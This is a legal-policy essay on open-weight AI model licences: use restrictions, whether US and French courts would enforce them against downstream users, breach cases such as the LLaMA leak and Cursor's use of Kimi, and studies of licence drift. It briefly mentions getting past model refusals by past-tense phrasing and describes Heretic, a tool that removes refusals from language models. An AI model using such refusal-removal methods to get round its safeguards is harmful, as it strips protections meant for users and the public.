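One reason to accept this is competition. Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's licence had become a liability, because people had several good alternatives and even a modest restriction could decide which one they picked. Some developers also make money from other products. NVIDIA sells the chips that run the models, so it gains when more people use its open models, whatever they use them for.

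The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, has written a permissive licence specifically for models, called OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights). A model release can include weights, code, documentation and data, and the foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) argues that existing licences did not suit this mixture or excluded some users and uses. OpenMDW sets out what recipients may do with whatever the publisher shares. It does not require the publisher to release any particular component, as TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains. Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Meta helped to develop the licence.

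When the Linux Foundation (2026) published version 1.1 of the OpenMDW licence in May, NVIDIA said it would use that version for future releases in four model families, including its Nemotron language models. The developer Arcee AI moved its whole Trinity family to the licence. It explained in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* that applying software licences to all the parts of a model release can leave ambiguities. In August the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve OpenMDW. By early September the discussion had more than 90 messages, and RedMonk thought concerns about the licence's definitions and triggers might cause the request to fail.

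Not all developers release their models under permissive terms. In RedMonk's survey of major models for *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), half of the 40 that were not closed had approved open-source licences and half had other terms. Willison reported that Z.AI's models were under the MIT licence in July 2025, but GLM-5.3 has the company's own licence. Moonshot's terms became stricter between K2 and K3. A developer that spends heavily on a very large model and makes money by hosting it has a reason to stop bigger companies from hosting it more cheaply.

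### The objection to use restrictions

A licence cannot meet the Open Source Definition if it discriminates against people, groups or fields of endeavour. Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation affirmed in *For Approval*, his submission of OpenMDW, that the licence meets this standard. OpenRAIL-M does not meet it, because it excludes fields of endeavour, for example by banning medical advice. The G7 governments proposed in 2026 to call models with such licences "Weights Available AI", the least open of four categories.

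Critics also find use restrictions vague. *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's blog, argues that adding moral or commercial restrictions to otherwise open licences creates confusion and legal uncertainty. Some of the wording in BigScience's licence is vague or too broad. Its ban on medical advice makes no exception for a doctor who checks every answer. Its ban on breaking any applicable law would cover a dissident who used the model to write pamphlets that her government had outlawed, though the drafters presumably did not intend this.

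BigCode concedes that its licence is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, and says that "open" here means free access, reuse and redistribution. It defends the restrictions by arguing that people who create a model should do what they can to prevent harm from it. In response to the criticism that the restrictions are vague, BigCode says that the drafters have to strike a balance, because very general restrictions are hard to apply and very narrow ones miss harmful uses. It welcomes suggestions.

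They have also improved the wording. BigCode's licence bans medical advice only if it is intended to replace a professional's. Its bans on discrimination require intent, whereas BigScience's also cover uses that merely have a discriminatory effect. These changes make the terms clearer and fairer to users, but give the licensor more to prove.

The RAIL Initiative adds that restrictions can deter misuse even if nobody is enforcing them, because a licensor always might. It leaves each licensor to decide whether to enforce them. This argument is reasonable but limited, because the people most easily deterred are careful ones. Someone making malware is unlikely to read the licence, while a hospital's lawyers may reject a model because of a clause that no licensor would use against a hospital.

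The RAIL Initiative suggests asking the licensor for permission when a restriction happens to cover a harmless use. That could work well when a user gets the model directly from its developer, but it works less well further down the chain. If the hospital uses OtherCorp's improved version of a BigScience model, OtherCorp probably cannot grant an exception, because its own licence obliges it to pass on the whole list of restrictions. The hospital would have to ask BigScience, which might no longer answer such requests.

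## Would a court enforce those terms, and against whom?

Suppose a developer publishes a language model under BigScience's responsible AI licence, which forbids impersonating people without their consent. Start-up A clicks a button to accept the licence, downloads the weights and fine-tunes them to imitate a person's writing style. It then reposts the new model under the permissive MIT licence, without the use restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) calls this practice "license laundering". Company B, which sells diet supplements, downloads the model from A's page and uses it to write endorsements in the names of real doctors without their consent.

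A has broken the pass-on clause, which required it to impose the developer's restrictions on B. B has done something the restrictions forbid, but never agreed to them. In the United States, the developer would have a reasonable contract claim against A, though it might win very little. It would have no good contract claim against B. It could sue B for copyright infringement only if it owned a copyright in the weights, which is doubtful.

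### Did A agree to the licence?

To sue A for breach of contract, the developer must first show that A agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley explain that most American courts enforce online terms if users had reasonable notice of them. One federal appeals court enforces "clickwrap" terms, which a user clicks to accept, but not "browsewrap" terms, which are only posted on a website. Sign-in pages that say users accept the terms by continuing fall between the two.

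A clicked a button, so the developer has a good claim against A. That claim would be much weaker if A had got the weights from a page that showed no terms, and many pages that repost weights show none. Meta lost a case against the data company Bright Data for a related reason. Rub writes in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* that the court found Bright Data had not "used" Facebook or Instagram in the sense of Meta's terms, because it collected public posts without logging in.

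A court would probably reject the argument that A got nothing in return for its promises. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, the developer's permission to copy them was worth nothing, but the developer also supplied the file, which it was free to withhold.

The developer was wise to put the restrictions in the licence itself. Some developers instead publish a model under a permissive licence and add a separate acceptable use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that such a policy conflicts with the licence, and that the licence often overrides the policy.

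### Conditions and promises

If the developer owns a copyright, it can sue A for infringement, as well as for breach of contract, only if A broke a condition of the licence and not just a promise.

The leading case on open-source licences is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Jacobsen managed a group that wrote free software for programming the chips in model trains. A competitor allegedly copied some of the group's files into its own product without including the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of its changes, all of which the licence required. The trial court thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused to order the competitor to stop.

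The appeals court disagreed. The licence allowed people to modify and distribute the software "provided that" they met its requirements. Those words usually create a condition under California law, according to the opinion in Google's *Contract and Copyright Remedies Available under Open Source Licenses*. The competitor argued that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because he gave the software away, but the court answered that the notices brought users and collaborators to his project. Stanford CIS (2008), a centre for internet law, noted that the court also recognised a legitimate interest in ensuring that the licence accompanies the work. A pass-on clause serves the same interest.

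Two years later, another appeals court made infringement harder to prove. Blizzard, which runs the online game World of Warcraft, banned software that plays the game automatically, and a company called MDY sold such a program. Blizzard argued that players who used the program infringed its copyright, because their computers copied the game into memory while they were breaking its rules.

In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) the court held that the ban was only a promise, because nothing in Blizzard's terms made permission to play depend on it. The court added that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work. Its example was a licence to make one copy of a book on condition that the licensee does not read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would be infringement, but reading those pages would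 only be a breach of contract. Without this limit, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by mentioning it in the licence.

Both rulings support treating BigScience's pass-on clause as a condition of the copyright licence, because it allows people to distribute the model "provided that" they meet listed conditions, and distribution is one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights. The ban on impersonation is harder to enforce through copyright. B's fake endorsements involve no more copying of the weights than honest advertisements would, so even if B had accepted the licence, the court that decided *MDY* might find only a breach of contract. BigCode's version of the licence makes permission conditional on obeying the list of forbidden uses, but that might not solve this problem.

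The two decisions may not be consistent. *Ninth Circuit's Mixed Opinion in Glider/WoW Bot Case* (2010), a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, questioned how the *MDY* test fits with *Jacobsen*, where the competitor had broken rules about attribution and describing changes.

### Can copyright law override the contract?

If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, the developer has to rely on contract, and A will probably argue preemption. Under this US rule, federal copyright law displaces state-law claims, including contract claims, that duplicate or conflict with it. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because Congress left some material unprotected so that everyone could use it.

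The developer's best precedent is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold a telephone directory on disc, with terms that banned commercial use. Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. Copyright generally doesn't protect telephone listings, so ProCD was in much the same position as a developer whose weights aren't protected by copyright. The appeals court in Chicago enforced the terms anyway. It reasoned that a "simple two-party contract" is not equivalent to a copyright, because the contract binds only the people who made it, while a copyright binds everyone. Under this approach, copyright law almost never displaces a contract.

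The appeals court in New York reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and its terms forbade copying the transcriptions. It accused Google of showing them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the people who did. The court held that copyright law displaced Genius's claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright already governs.

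In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts by X's users. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco held that enforcing X's terms would undermine copyright policy. He reasoned that the terms would let X exclude people from material it did not own and would override fair use, the exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. *Contractual Override* (2025) notes that the Copyright Act makes an owner's exclusive rights subject to such exceptions. Alsup also objected that X had imposed the same terms on hundreds of millions of people.

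Rub, a law professor who had urged courts to take this approach, pointed out that a company cannot avoid the ruling by redrafting its terms. But he doubted that the ruling would settle the question, and noted that LinkedIn had eventually won a similar dispute by enforcing its user agreement.

A would therefore much rather defend the case in New York than in Chicago.

### Why bans on harmful uses may survive

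Henderson and Lemley think preemption is most likely to defeat terms that restrict competition, such as a ban on using a model's output to train a rival. The developer usually owns no copyright in the output, so a ban on reusing it closely resembles Genius's claim. Such terms can also be challenged under competition law, and California refuses to enforce agreements not to compete. Many developers defend their own training on other people's work as fair use, so they would be asking a court to deny their competitors the same freedom.

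A ban on impersonation has a better chance because it protects people's control over their identity, which has little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley compare it to a case about surfers whose photograph appeared in an Abercrombie & Fitch advertising campaign. The company named the surfers and sold shirts like the ones they were wearing. Their claim survived because it concerned the use of their identities to sell clothes, not just the republication of a photograph. B's use of the doctors' names is similar. Alsup also accepted that state privacy laws should survive preemption.

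Whether a court would enforce a restriction depends partly on its wording. Henderson and Lemley think that if Midjourney had carried out its threat against users who infringed copyright, its claim would have resembled those that failed in *Genius* and *X Corp*. Requiring intent, as some responsible AI licences do, would probably not help, because courts have said that an intent requirement narrows a claim without changing its nature.

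Unfortunately for the developer, A broke the pass-on clause rather than impersonating anyone. That clause controls how people distribute copies, so it is a strong condition if the developer has a copyright, but a vulnerable contract term if it does not. The developer could reply that it objects only to A leaving out a safety rule, not to A distributing the model, but that might not persuade a court that follows *Genius*.

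### What could the developer win from A?

A successful contract claim would usually give the developer less than a copyright claim, according to Google's chapter and the digital rights group EFF.

| | Breach of contract | Copyright infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Enough to put the developer where it would have been if A had kept its promise | Actual losses and A's profits from the infringement, or a sum of up to $150,000 per work |
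| Court orders | Only if money is not an adequate remedy | Orders to stop copying or adapting the work, and seizure of copies |
| Legal costs | Each side normally pays its own | The winner can ask the court to make the loser pay |

The developer gave the model away, so it lost no sales when A dropped the restrictions. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* reports that Alsup wrote in *X Corp* that under California law a breach of contract "without damage is not actionable". The developer might blame A for reputational harm from B's endorsements, but it would have to show the harm was foreseeable when A accepted the licence. X lost another case partly on this point, after suing a campaign group that scraped the site and published critical reports. Rub writes that the court held the resulting loss of advertisers had not been foreseeable when the parties agreed to the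 terms.

An order requiring A to restore the restrictions or take down the model would be more useful. American courts seldom order people to perform contracts, but *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (Meeker, 2024) describes one attempt to get such an order. The Software Freedom Conservancy sued Vizio under the GPL, an open-source licence that requires distributors to share their source code. It sought no damages, only an order to release the code. Vizio argued that this was a copyright case for the federal courts, but a federal judge sent it back to state court.

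*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) describes a case in which a court enforced a licence as a contract even though copyright did not protect the data. The court sent the case back for a permanent injunction against the unauthorised use. A developer could ask for a similar injunction against A, but it would not remove the model from B's computers.

### Can the developer reach B?

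B can answer a contract claim by saying that it never agreed to the developer's licence. It saw only the MIT licence on A's page, which does not mention impersonation. If the developer sent B the original terms now, contract law would still not require B to follow them.

If the developer owned a copyright in the weights, it could sue B for infringement. A could not give B permission that A did not have, just as the BBC could not free ABC from Monty Python's restrictions. B might argue that the developer's licence lets anyone copy the model, but B would then be relying on a licence whose terms it had broken. If the weights have no copyright, B needs no permission, which is why Henderson and Lemley doubt that most model licences can bind people who never agreed to them.

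The developer might claim that B interfered with its contract with A. In *MDY* the court left a similar claim for trial, where there was evidence that MDY's founder knew Blizzard banned automated play and kept selling the program. B, however, knew nothing about A's promise. The claim would be stronger if B had asked A to remove the restrictions, though preemption might still defeat it.

Some software companies have tried to attach their terms to each copy so that the terms bind whoever gets it next. Molly Shaffer Van Houweling called such terms "new servitudes" in the title of a 2008 article. Blizzard, for example, let players transfer a game only to someone who accepted the licence, and the program asked for acceptance again when it first ran. The new player therefore made their own agreement with Blizzard, which avoided the privity problem.

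It is difficult to make everyone who receives the weights accept a licence, because the file itself has no way to require acceptance. The developer could supply a program that shows the licence before loading the model, but a recipient could use a different program. Henderson and Lemley add that the developer may have no property right in the weights on which to base the terms.

### Does control end when a copy is sold?

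Even a developer with undisputed intellectual property rights could lose some control over a copy by selling it, under a legal rule called exhaustion. The printer company Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges to customers who agreed to use them only once and not to resell them. Impression Products acquired the empty cartridges, refilled them and sold them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when it sold that cartridge. Lexmark might still sue its customers for breaking their promises, but it could not use its patents against Impression.

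The EU's Court of Justice applied exhaustion to downloaded software in *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012). It held that Oracle had sold a copy when it let a customer download a program and use it indefinitely for a fee. The customer could resell that copy even though Oracle's licence prohibited resale, as long as the customer made its own copy unusable.

These rulings would not help A much. Exhaustion lets the owner of a copy pass that copy on, but A kept its copy and let strangers make new ones. A also paid nothing for the weights, so a European court might not treat the transfer as a sale.

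An American court would also ask whether A owned its copy or only had a licence to use it. Under the test applied in *MDY*, a user is a licensee rather than an owner only if the copyright owner says the copy is licensed, significantly restricts its transfer and imposes notable restrictions on its use. BigScience's licence lets people pass the model on freely, so A may well own its copy, though that would not entitle A to publish further copies.

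Exhaustion would matter more if the developer sold robots with the weights stored inside. A buyer could resell a robot, and the developer would struggle to use its intellectual property rights to enforce a list of forbidden uses against the next owner.

### Copyright misuse, digital locks and hacking

A developer that sued for infringement might face the defence of copyright misuse, which stops owners from using a copyright to gain control that copyright law does not give them. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company lost to this defence because its licence barred customers from developing competing products for 99 years. A ban on impersonation is unlikely to count as misuse, but a ban on developing rival models might.

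The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. Anyone can download openly released weights, so there is no lock to break. The US Copyright Office has rejected the argument that a model's refusals are a lock that fine-tuning breaks. Henderson and Lemley point out that people can bypass some refusals by putting a question in the past tense.

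Developers that encrypt their weights might have a better claim, if copyright protects the weights at all. Courts disagree about whether breaking a digital lock is unlawful when it has no connection with infringement. The court in *MDY* required no such connection, but another appeals court had required one in a dispute over garage door openers, according to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Says DMCA Anticircumvention Provision Gives New Access Prevention Right* (2011). Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports a ruling that the copyright owner need not have approved the specific lock if it had broadly authorised access controls. That might help a developer that relies on a hosting site's locks.

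The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-access law, does not help the developer either. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that people do not break it merely by misusing information they are entitled to access, and A and B both have the complete model on their own machines.

### How much of this is a mirage?

Henderson and Lemley conclude that AI terms of use are "built on a house of sand", especially for openly released models. They allow that a narrow ban on a specific harm might bind someone who actually agreed to it, particularly in courts that follow *ProCD*. They mostly welcome the weakness of the other terms, because they do not want AI companies to create private copyrights by contract. They would rather legislatures and courts prohibit harmful uses directly. In B's case this seems sensible, since the doctors themselves could probably sue B for using their names.

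A recent case suggests that contracts may be easier to enforce than this. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic argued that federal copyright law displaced the claims. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act*. She sits on the same court as Alsup did when he decided *X Corp*. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) reported that her ruling described some of the claims as concerning limits on the "method and purpose of access". A limit on the purpose of access resembles a use restriction in a model licence.

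However, Thompson was deciding which court should hear the case, and Anthropic raised preemption again in state court. Miller (2026) reported in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that the judge at the August hearing seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about users' privacy but did not indicate how he would rule. A developer could make a similar argument for a licence term that protects the public from impersonation, but less easily for the pass-on clause.

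The case also illustrates a conflict of interest that Henderson and Lemley identified. AI companies that train on other people's websites may gain more from weak terms of use than from being able to enforce their own.

### Would France be different?

French law has no equivalent of American copyright preemption, so the developer's contract with A might be easier to enforce in France. A developer there might even be better off against A if its weights were not a protected database. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a Dutch case about a website that collected the airline's flight data, the EU's Court of Justice held that the database directive does not stop the owner of a database from restricting its use by contract if neither copyright nor the special EU database right protects it. The directive's exceptions for users apply only to databases the directive protects.

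A French court would still ask whether A knew of the standard terms and accepted them. It could also disregard a non-negotiable term that created a significant imbalance between the parties, but a ban on impersonation is unlikely to do that. The developer would have a better chance of getting an order to restore the restrictions, because ordering a party to perform is an ordinary remedy in French law. A court can refuse the order if performance is impossible or would cost A far more than it is worth to the developer.

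French courts also enforce free software licences through copyright. The company Entr'Ouvert accused the telecoms group Orange of using its software in a government project without following the GPL. Lower courts treated the dispute as purely contractual, but France's highest court rejected that view in 2022. In 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered Orange to pay hundreds of thousands of euros for infringement. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites this ruling in its audit of model licences. Entr'Ouvert's programmers wrote the software, so the case does not show that weights would get the same protection.

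The developer would also have difficulty holding B liable in France. Under the civil code, a contract creates obligations only for the parties, but outsiders must respect the legal situation it creates. Someone who knowingly helps another person break a contract can therefore be liable. B did not know about A's promise when it downloaded the model. If B learned of the promise and then asked A for an updated version without the restrictions, the developer would have a better case against it.

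### A signed licence with a known customer

Many of these problems are less serious if the developer gives the weights to one known customer under a signed contract. If a bank signed a contract to run the model on its own computers, there would be no doubt that it had agreed to the terms, and preemption would be less of a threat. Alsup distinguished X's mass terms from an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", and Rub thinks the case against preemption is much stronger for negotiated agreements. A promise to pay for the model would also help in many courts.

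The contract can require the bank to keep the weights secret, limit which employees can access them and delete every copy when the licence ends. The weights would still be a trade secret, so if the bank sold them to B, the developer could sue B even without a contract with B, as long as B knew or should have known that the bank had no right to sell them.

An audit clause helps the developer detect breaches, for example by letting its accountants inspect the bank's records of who used the model and where the copies are. The bank may resist showing outsiders its customers' data, so the parties might agree on an independent auditor who reports only breaches. Even then, an employee could take a copy home without leaving a trace in the records.

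The parties can also agree in advance on the damages for a breach, so that the developer does not have to prove its loss. For example, the bank might promise to pay $5 million if it allows the weights to leak. American courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum was a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, but not if it was a penalty. The developer should therefore keep a record of how it arrived at the figure. A French judge could reduce the sum if it was plainly excessive, or increase it if it was absurdly low.

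*Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes contracts as a workaround that AI companies already use to decide who benefits from what a system learns through training, fine-tuning and feedback. A developer could use a contract to require the bank to hand back its fine-tuned weights, or to forbid fine-tuning altogether. The bank will probably want something in return, such as a lower price or a promise that the developer will not withdraw the model without notice.

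## What has happened when licence terms were broken?

Henderson and Lemley found that by 2025 some AI developers had enforced their terms of use by suspending accounts on services they hosted, but none had gone to court for damages or an injunction, even though there were "perfect test cases". For example, the licences of openly released image generators almost always forbid making sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people had used the models to do this.

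Developers have responded to breaches in other ways, by sending takedown notices, making statements to the press and, in one case, congratulating a company that had left out their model's name.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link to the whole model on the message board 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. CyberScoop reported that one person used Meta's GitHub page to ask the company to add the link there.

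If an approved researcher leaked the model, that person broke the licence, but Meta would have had to identify them. The people hosting the copies may never have accepted the licence. Meta therefore relied on copyright. On 20 March 2023, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice about a repository called llama-dl. Meta (2023) claimed to own the copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA, and asked GitHub to remove access and take action against the account holder. The sender had checked a sample of the repository's copies and believed that most or all of them also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

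Takedown notices suit a developer whose copyright is doubtful, because a hosting site will usually act on one before any court has decided whether the copyright exists. But under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, if a user objects, GitHub restores the material 10 to 14 days later unless the copyright owner sues. A developer that wants the files to stay down then has to defend its copyright in court. Some people objected to Meta's notices, and Meta eventually gave up.

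Hugging Face dealt with one of Meta's requests in public. In *Legal issue(s)*, a staff member, osanseviero, posted the request on the page it concerned and asked Meta and the page's owner to respond there. Even a fully cooperative host could not have recalled the weights, because they were also circulating through BitTorrent, which lets users send files directly to each other.

In June 2023 US senators, including Hawley (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. The next month Meta released Llama 2 to the public rather than going back to tighter control, and relied on a licence with a list of prohibited uses to limit what people did with it.

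### A military model in China

Llama 2's licence terms prohibited military uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. The researchers had described their work in a published paper, so nobody had to trace the weights.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. It could do little more, because it could not switch off the researchers' copy and would have had trouble enforcing an American judgment against a foreign army. A few days later, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use by announcing that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

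### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Within hours a developer discovered that Cursor had built it on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to the investor Tunguz. The clue was a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor confirmed the finding after users pressed it for an explanation. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

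The licence applied regardless of that proportion. Like K3's licence, it had a naming rule, which required large products to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently. *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* put Cursor's revenue at roughly $167 million a month, more than eight times the rule's $20 million threshold.

Cursor therefore looked like an ideal company to sue, because it had a known address, plenty of money and a breach that anyone could check by opening the product. But Moonshot responded, "This is the open model ecosystem we love to support." According to Best AI Tools, it also described Cursor's use as an authorised commercial partnership through another company, Fireworks AI.

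Moonshot's statement makes it uncertain whether Cursor broke the licence. A developer can waive its own terms, and the arrangement with Fireworks may have replaced the naming rule. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission, and Cursor and Moonshot still seem to have a good relationship. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, is built on the same base model.

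### Rakuten and DeepSeek

In the same month, the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 under the Apache licence. Rakuten says the model has about 700 billion parameters and was developed by "leveraging the best from the open-source community". Outsiders soon identified DeepSeek V3 as the base model. KOCPC, a small technology site, reported that the configuration file gave the model's type as "deepseek_v3", and that the number of layers and other settings matched those of DeepSeek V3. It also reported that Rakuten had deleted DeepSeek's MIT licence file and added a file of notices.

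How serious this was depends on which version of V3 Rakuten started from, which remains unclear. DeepSeek originally released V3's code under the MIT licence but the weights under its own licence, as a forum post in *DeepSeek-R1* points out. In March 2025 it released an improved V3 under MIT, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025).

If Rakuten used the improved version, it left out a copyright notice and a short licence text, which it could easily restore. Using the original version would be worse, because an Apache label would have hidden a list of forbidden uses from everyone who downloaded Rakuten's model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* counts DeepSeek's own licence among those that include a use policy.

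People caught both Cursor and Rakuten because the original model's name was still visible in a file or an identifier. A company that renamed everything would be harder to catch, unless the developer had hidden an identifying mark in the weights. The known cases may therefore overrepresent careless companies.

### Meta's notice to Heretic

In May 2026 a company acting for Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a free software project whose program stops language models from refusing requests. This step resembles an artist's enforcement of the right of integrity. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* summarises the project's own account. Heretic announced that it was "recanting" and removed every model derived from Llama from its repositories. The summary leaves unclear whether Meta relied on copyright, a trademark or a licence term.

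The recipient complied with the notice in full, unlike many recipients of Meta's 2023 notices. But Heretic set up a mirror site in Germany, planned others, and started work on ways to keep its remaining models available without depending on any one hosting company. The program that made the altered models is still free to download, so anyone who has a Llama model can repeat the process at home.

### Counting lost licences

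Disputes like these reach the press mainly when the companies are well known. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have tried to measure how often licence terms disappear in general, a process they call "license drift" (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*). They searched GitHub for Python files that named any of 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face, and analysed the code to check that each program ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment. They then scanned each project's files for licences and compared these with the model's licence.

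Much the same group published two more studies in 2026. *Don't Trust the Label* followed licence labels from datasets to models and then applications, and *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* checked whether people kept the notices that even permissive licences require. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, by a separate team (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), looked at what happens when someone derives one model from another.

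| Study | What the researchers followed | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues | 362,424 links from a model to an application | 35.5% conflicted with the model's licence; only 0.4% of applications kept the terms of a machine-learning licence |
| *Don't Trust the Label* | 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application | Machine-learning licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application |
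| *Permissive-Washing* | 28,724 chains with permissive labels throughout | Where a model had complete notices, 5.75% of applications kept them |
| Laufer and colleagues | 320,065 links from a model to one derived from it | The licence changed in 15% of cases, mostly to a less restrictive one |

In 85 percent of the conflicts that Jewitt and colleagues found, an application with a permissive licence used a model with a machine-learning licence, meaning one written for models, such as a RAIL or Meta's Llama licence.

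A permissive label on an application is weak evidence that anyone broke a licence. Suppose a student writes a program that uses BigCode's model StarCoder and publishes it under the MIT licence. The label covers the code she wrote. Her program may contain no weights, only an instruction to download StarCoder from Hugging Face, where its responsible AI licence still applies. If so, she has arguably not distributed the model, and the pass-on clause may not require anything of her. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a known licence had dropped the model's type of licence. Some of the developers of those 314 applications were probably in the student's position.

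Another finding by Jewitt and colleagues supports this reading: 81.5 percent of projects that connect to proprietary models over the internet also have permissive licences. Such a project normally has no copy of the model, so its licence can hardly be an attempt to relicense one.

The rate of conflict also depends on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues found a rate of 35.5 percent by assuming that an application must include the terms of a machine-learning licence even if its own code is under another licence. The rate fell to 3.2 percent when they applied a compatibility table from the European Commission's licensing tool, and to 1.1 percent with a table from an earlier study. They argue, reasonably, that these older tables were designed for ordinary software and miss use restrictions. Still, the 35.5 percent figure depends on their interpretation of what the licences require,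 so it is not a count of proven breaches.

Fine-tuned models are better evidence, because a fine-tuned model contains its parent's weights in altered form. Google's older Gemma licence required anyone who passed on a modified model to include a copy of the licence. But Laufer and colleagues found that when people who built on Gemma changed the licence label, they most often changed it to Apache or MIT. The researchers suggest that market and social pressure towards openness outweighs "the specter of legal enforcement". Not all of the roughly 48,000 changes they counted were breaches, since some licences allow relabelling and some people may have kept the original terms in a separate file. But the changes were consistently towards more open licences, which is hard to explain by accident.

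People also ignore terms that take almost no effort to follow. *Permissive-Washing* found the full licence text with only 4.2 percent of the permissively labelled models it checked. Well-known organisations did no better. Only 1.5 percent of their models and datasets on Hugging Face had both the licence text and a copyright notice, so users often had no notice to preserve. Rakuten's omission was ordinary by this standard and drew attention largely because Rakuten had promoted its model as Japan's strongest.

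### What the counts miss

None of these studies observed what people did with the models. A bank that runs a Llama model internally and follows every restriction leaves no trace on GitHub, and neither does someone who considered impersonating a colleague but decided not to because of the licence. If use restrictions deter misuse, as the RAIL Initiative argues, these figures would not show it.

The studies also miss the worst breaches. A man who uses an image generator to make fake nudes of a neighbour, for example, has no reason to publish an application, so no licence label changes. The studies may therefore overstate how often software developers break licences while providing almost no evidence about harmful use.

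The samples are also selective. *Don't Trust the Label* could include only models that declare their training data, about 7 percent of those on Hugging Face, and the researchers do not know whether these models' developers are more or less careful than others. Use restrictions are not the norm. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that 17.8 percent of 500 leading open-weight models had a custom licence with a use policy, and another 3.4 percent, all from Google's Gemma family, had a separate policy.

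### What publicity can fix

Publicity works quite well for getting companies to add missing credits. The evidence is often in a public file, the company has a reputation to protect, and it only has to add a line of text. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, was worth $29.3 billion, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, so it had much more to lose from looking dishonest than from displaying two words. Cursor's own users demanded the credit, so Moonshot did not need a lawyer to get it.

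Publicity is much less effective against harmful uses by anonymous people. Someone who makes sexual images of a classmate has no brand to protect, and adding the licence text to his files would not help her. The developer may never hear about the images, and if it does, it still has to identify him, perhaps with help from a host that may know only his username. Public authorities have brought some cases over such images, and hosts can remove the models used to make them, but formal requests to hosts were rare in the early years. Hugging Face's public list of takedown requests from governments and industry had ten entries in November 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023).

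### Why developers have not sued

Henderson and Lemley think the main reason is that the claims are weak, since developers probably have no copyright in their weights. A comparison with ordinary software supports this. Software owners do sue over terms as modest as the ones Rakuten neglected, and sometimes win. Besides the French judgment against Orange, *Don't Trust the Label* cites a Milan court's ruling that a distributor lost its permission and infringed copyright by ignoring the conditions of the permissive BSD software licence. Suing over a model would cost about the same, but software owners have a stronger copyright claim because people wrote their code.

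Developers' inability to afford lawsuits is a less convincing explanation. Henderson and Lemley point out that developers include some of the world's largest companies, that lawyers might take the most serious cases for free, and that a winner might recover its legal fees. But a lawsuit that a developer can afford may still not be worth the money. If it costs $500,000 and stops one of a thousand people who are misusing a model, the developer will probably recover little, and the other 999 can carry on.

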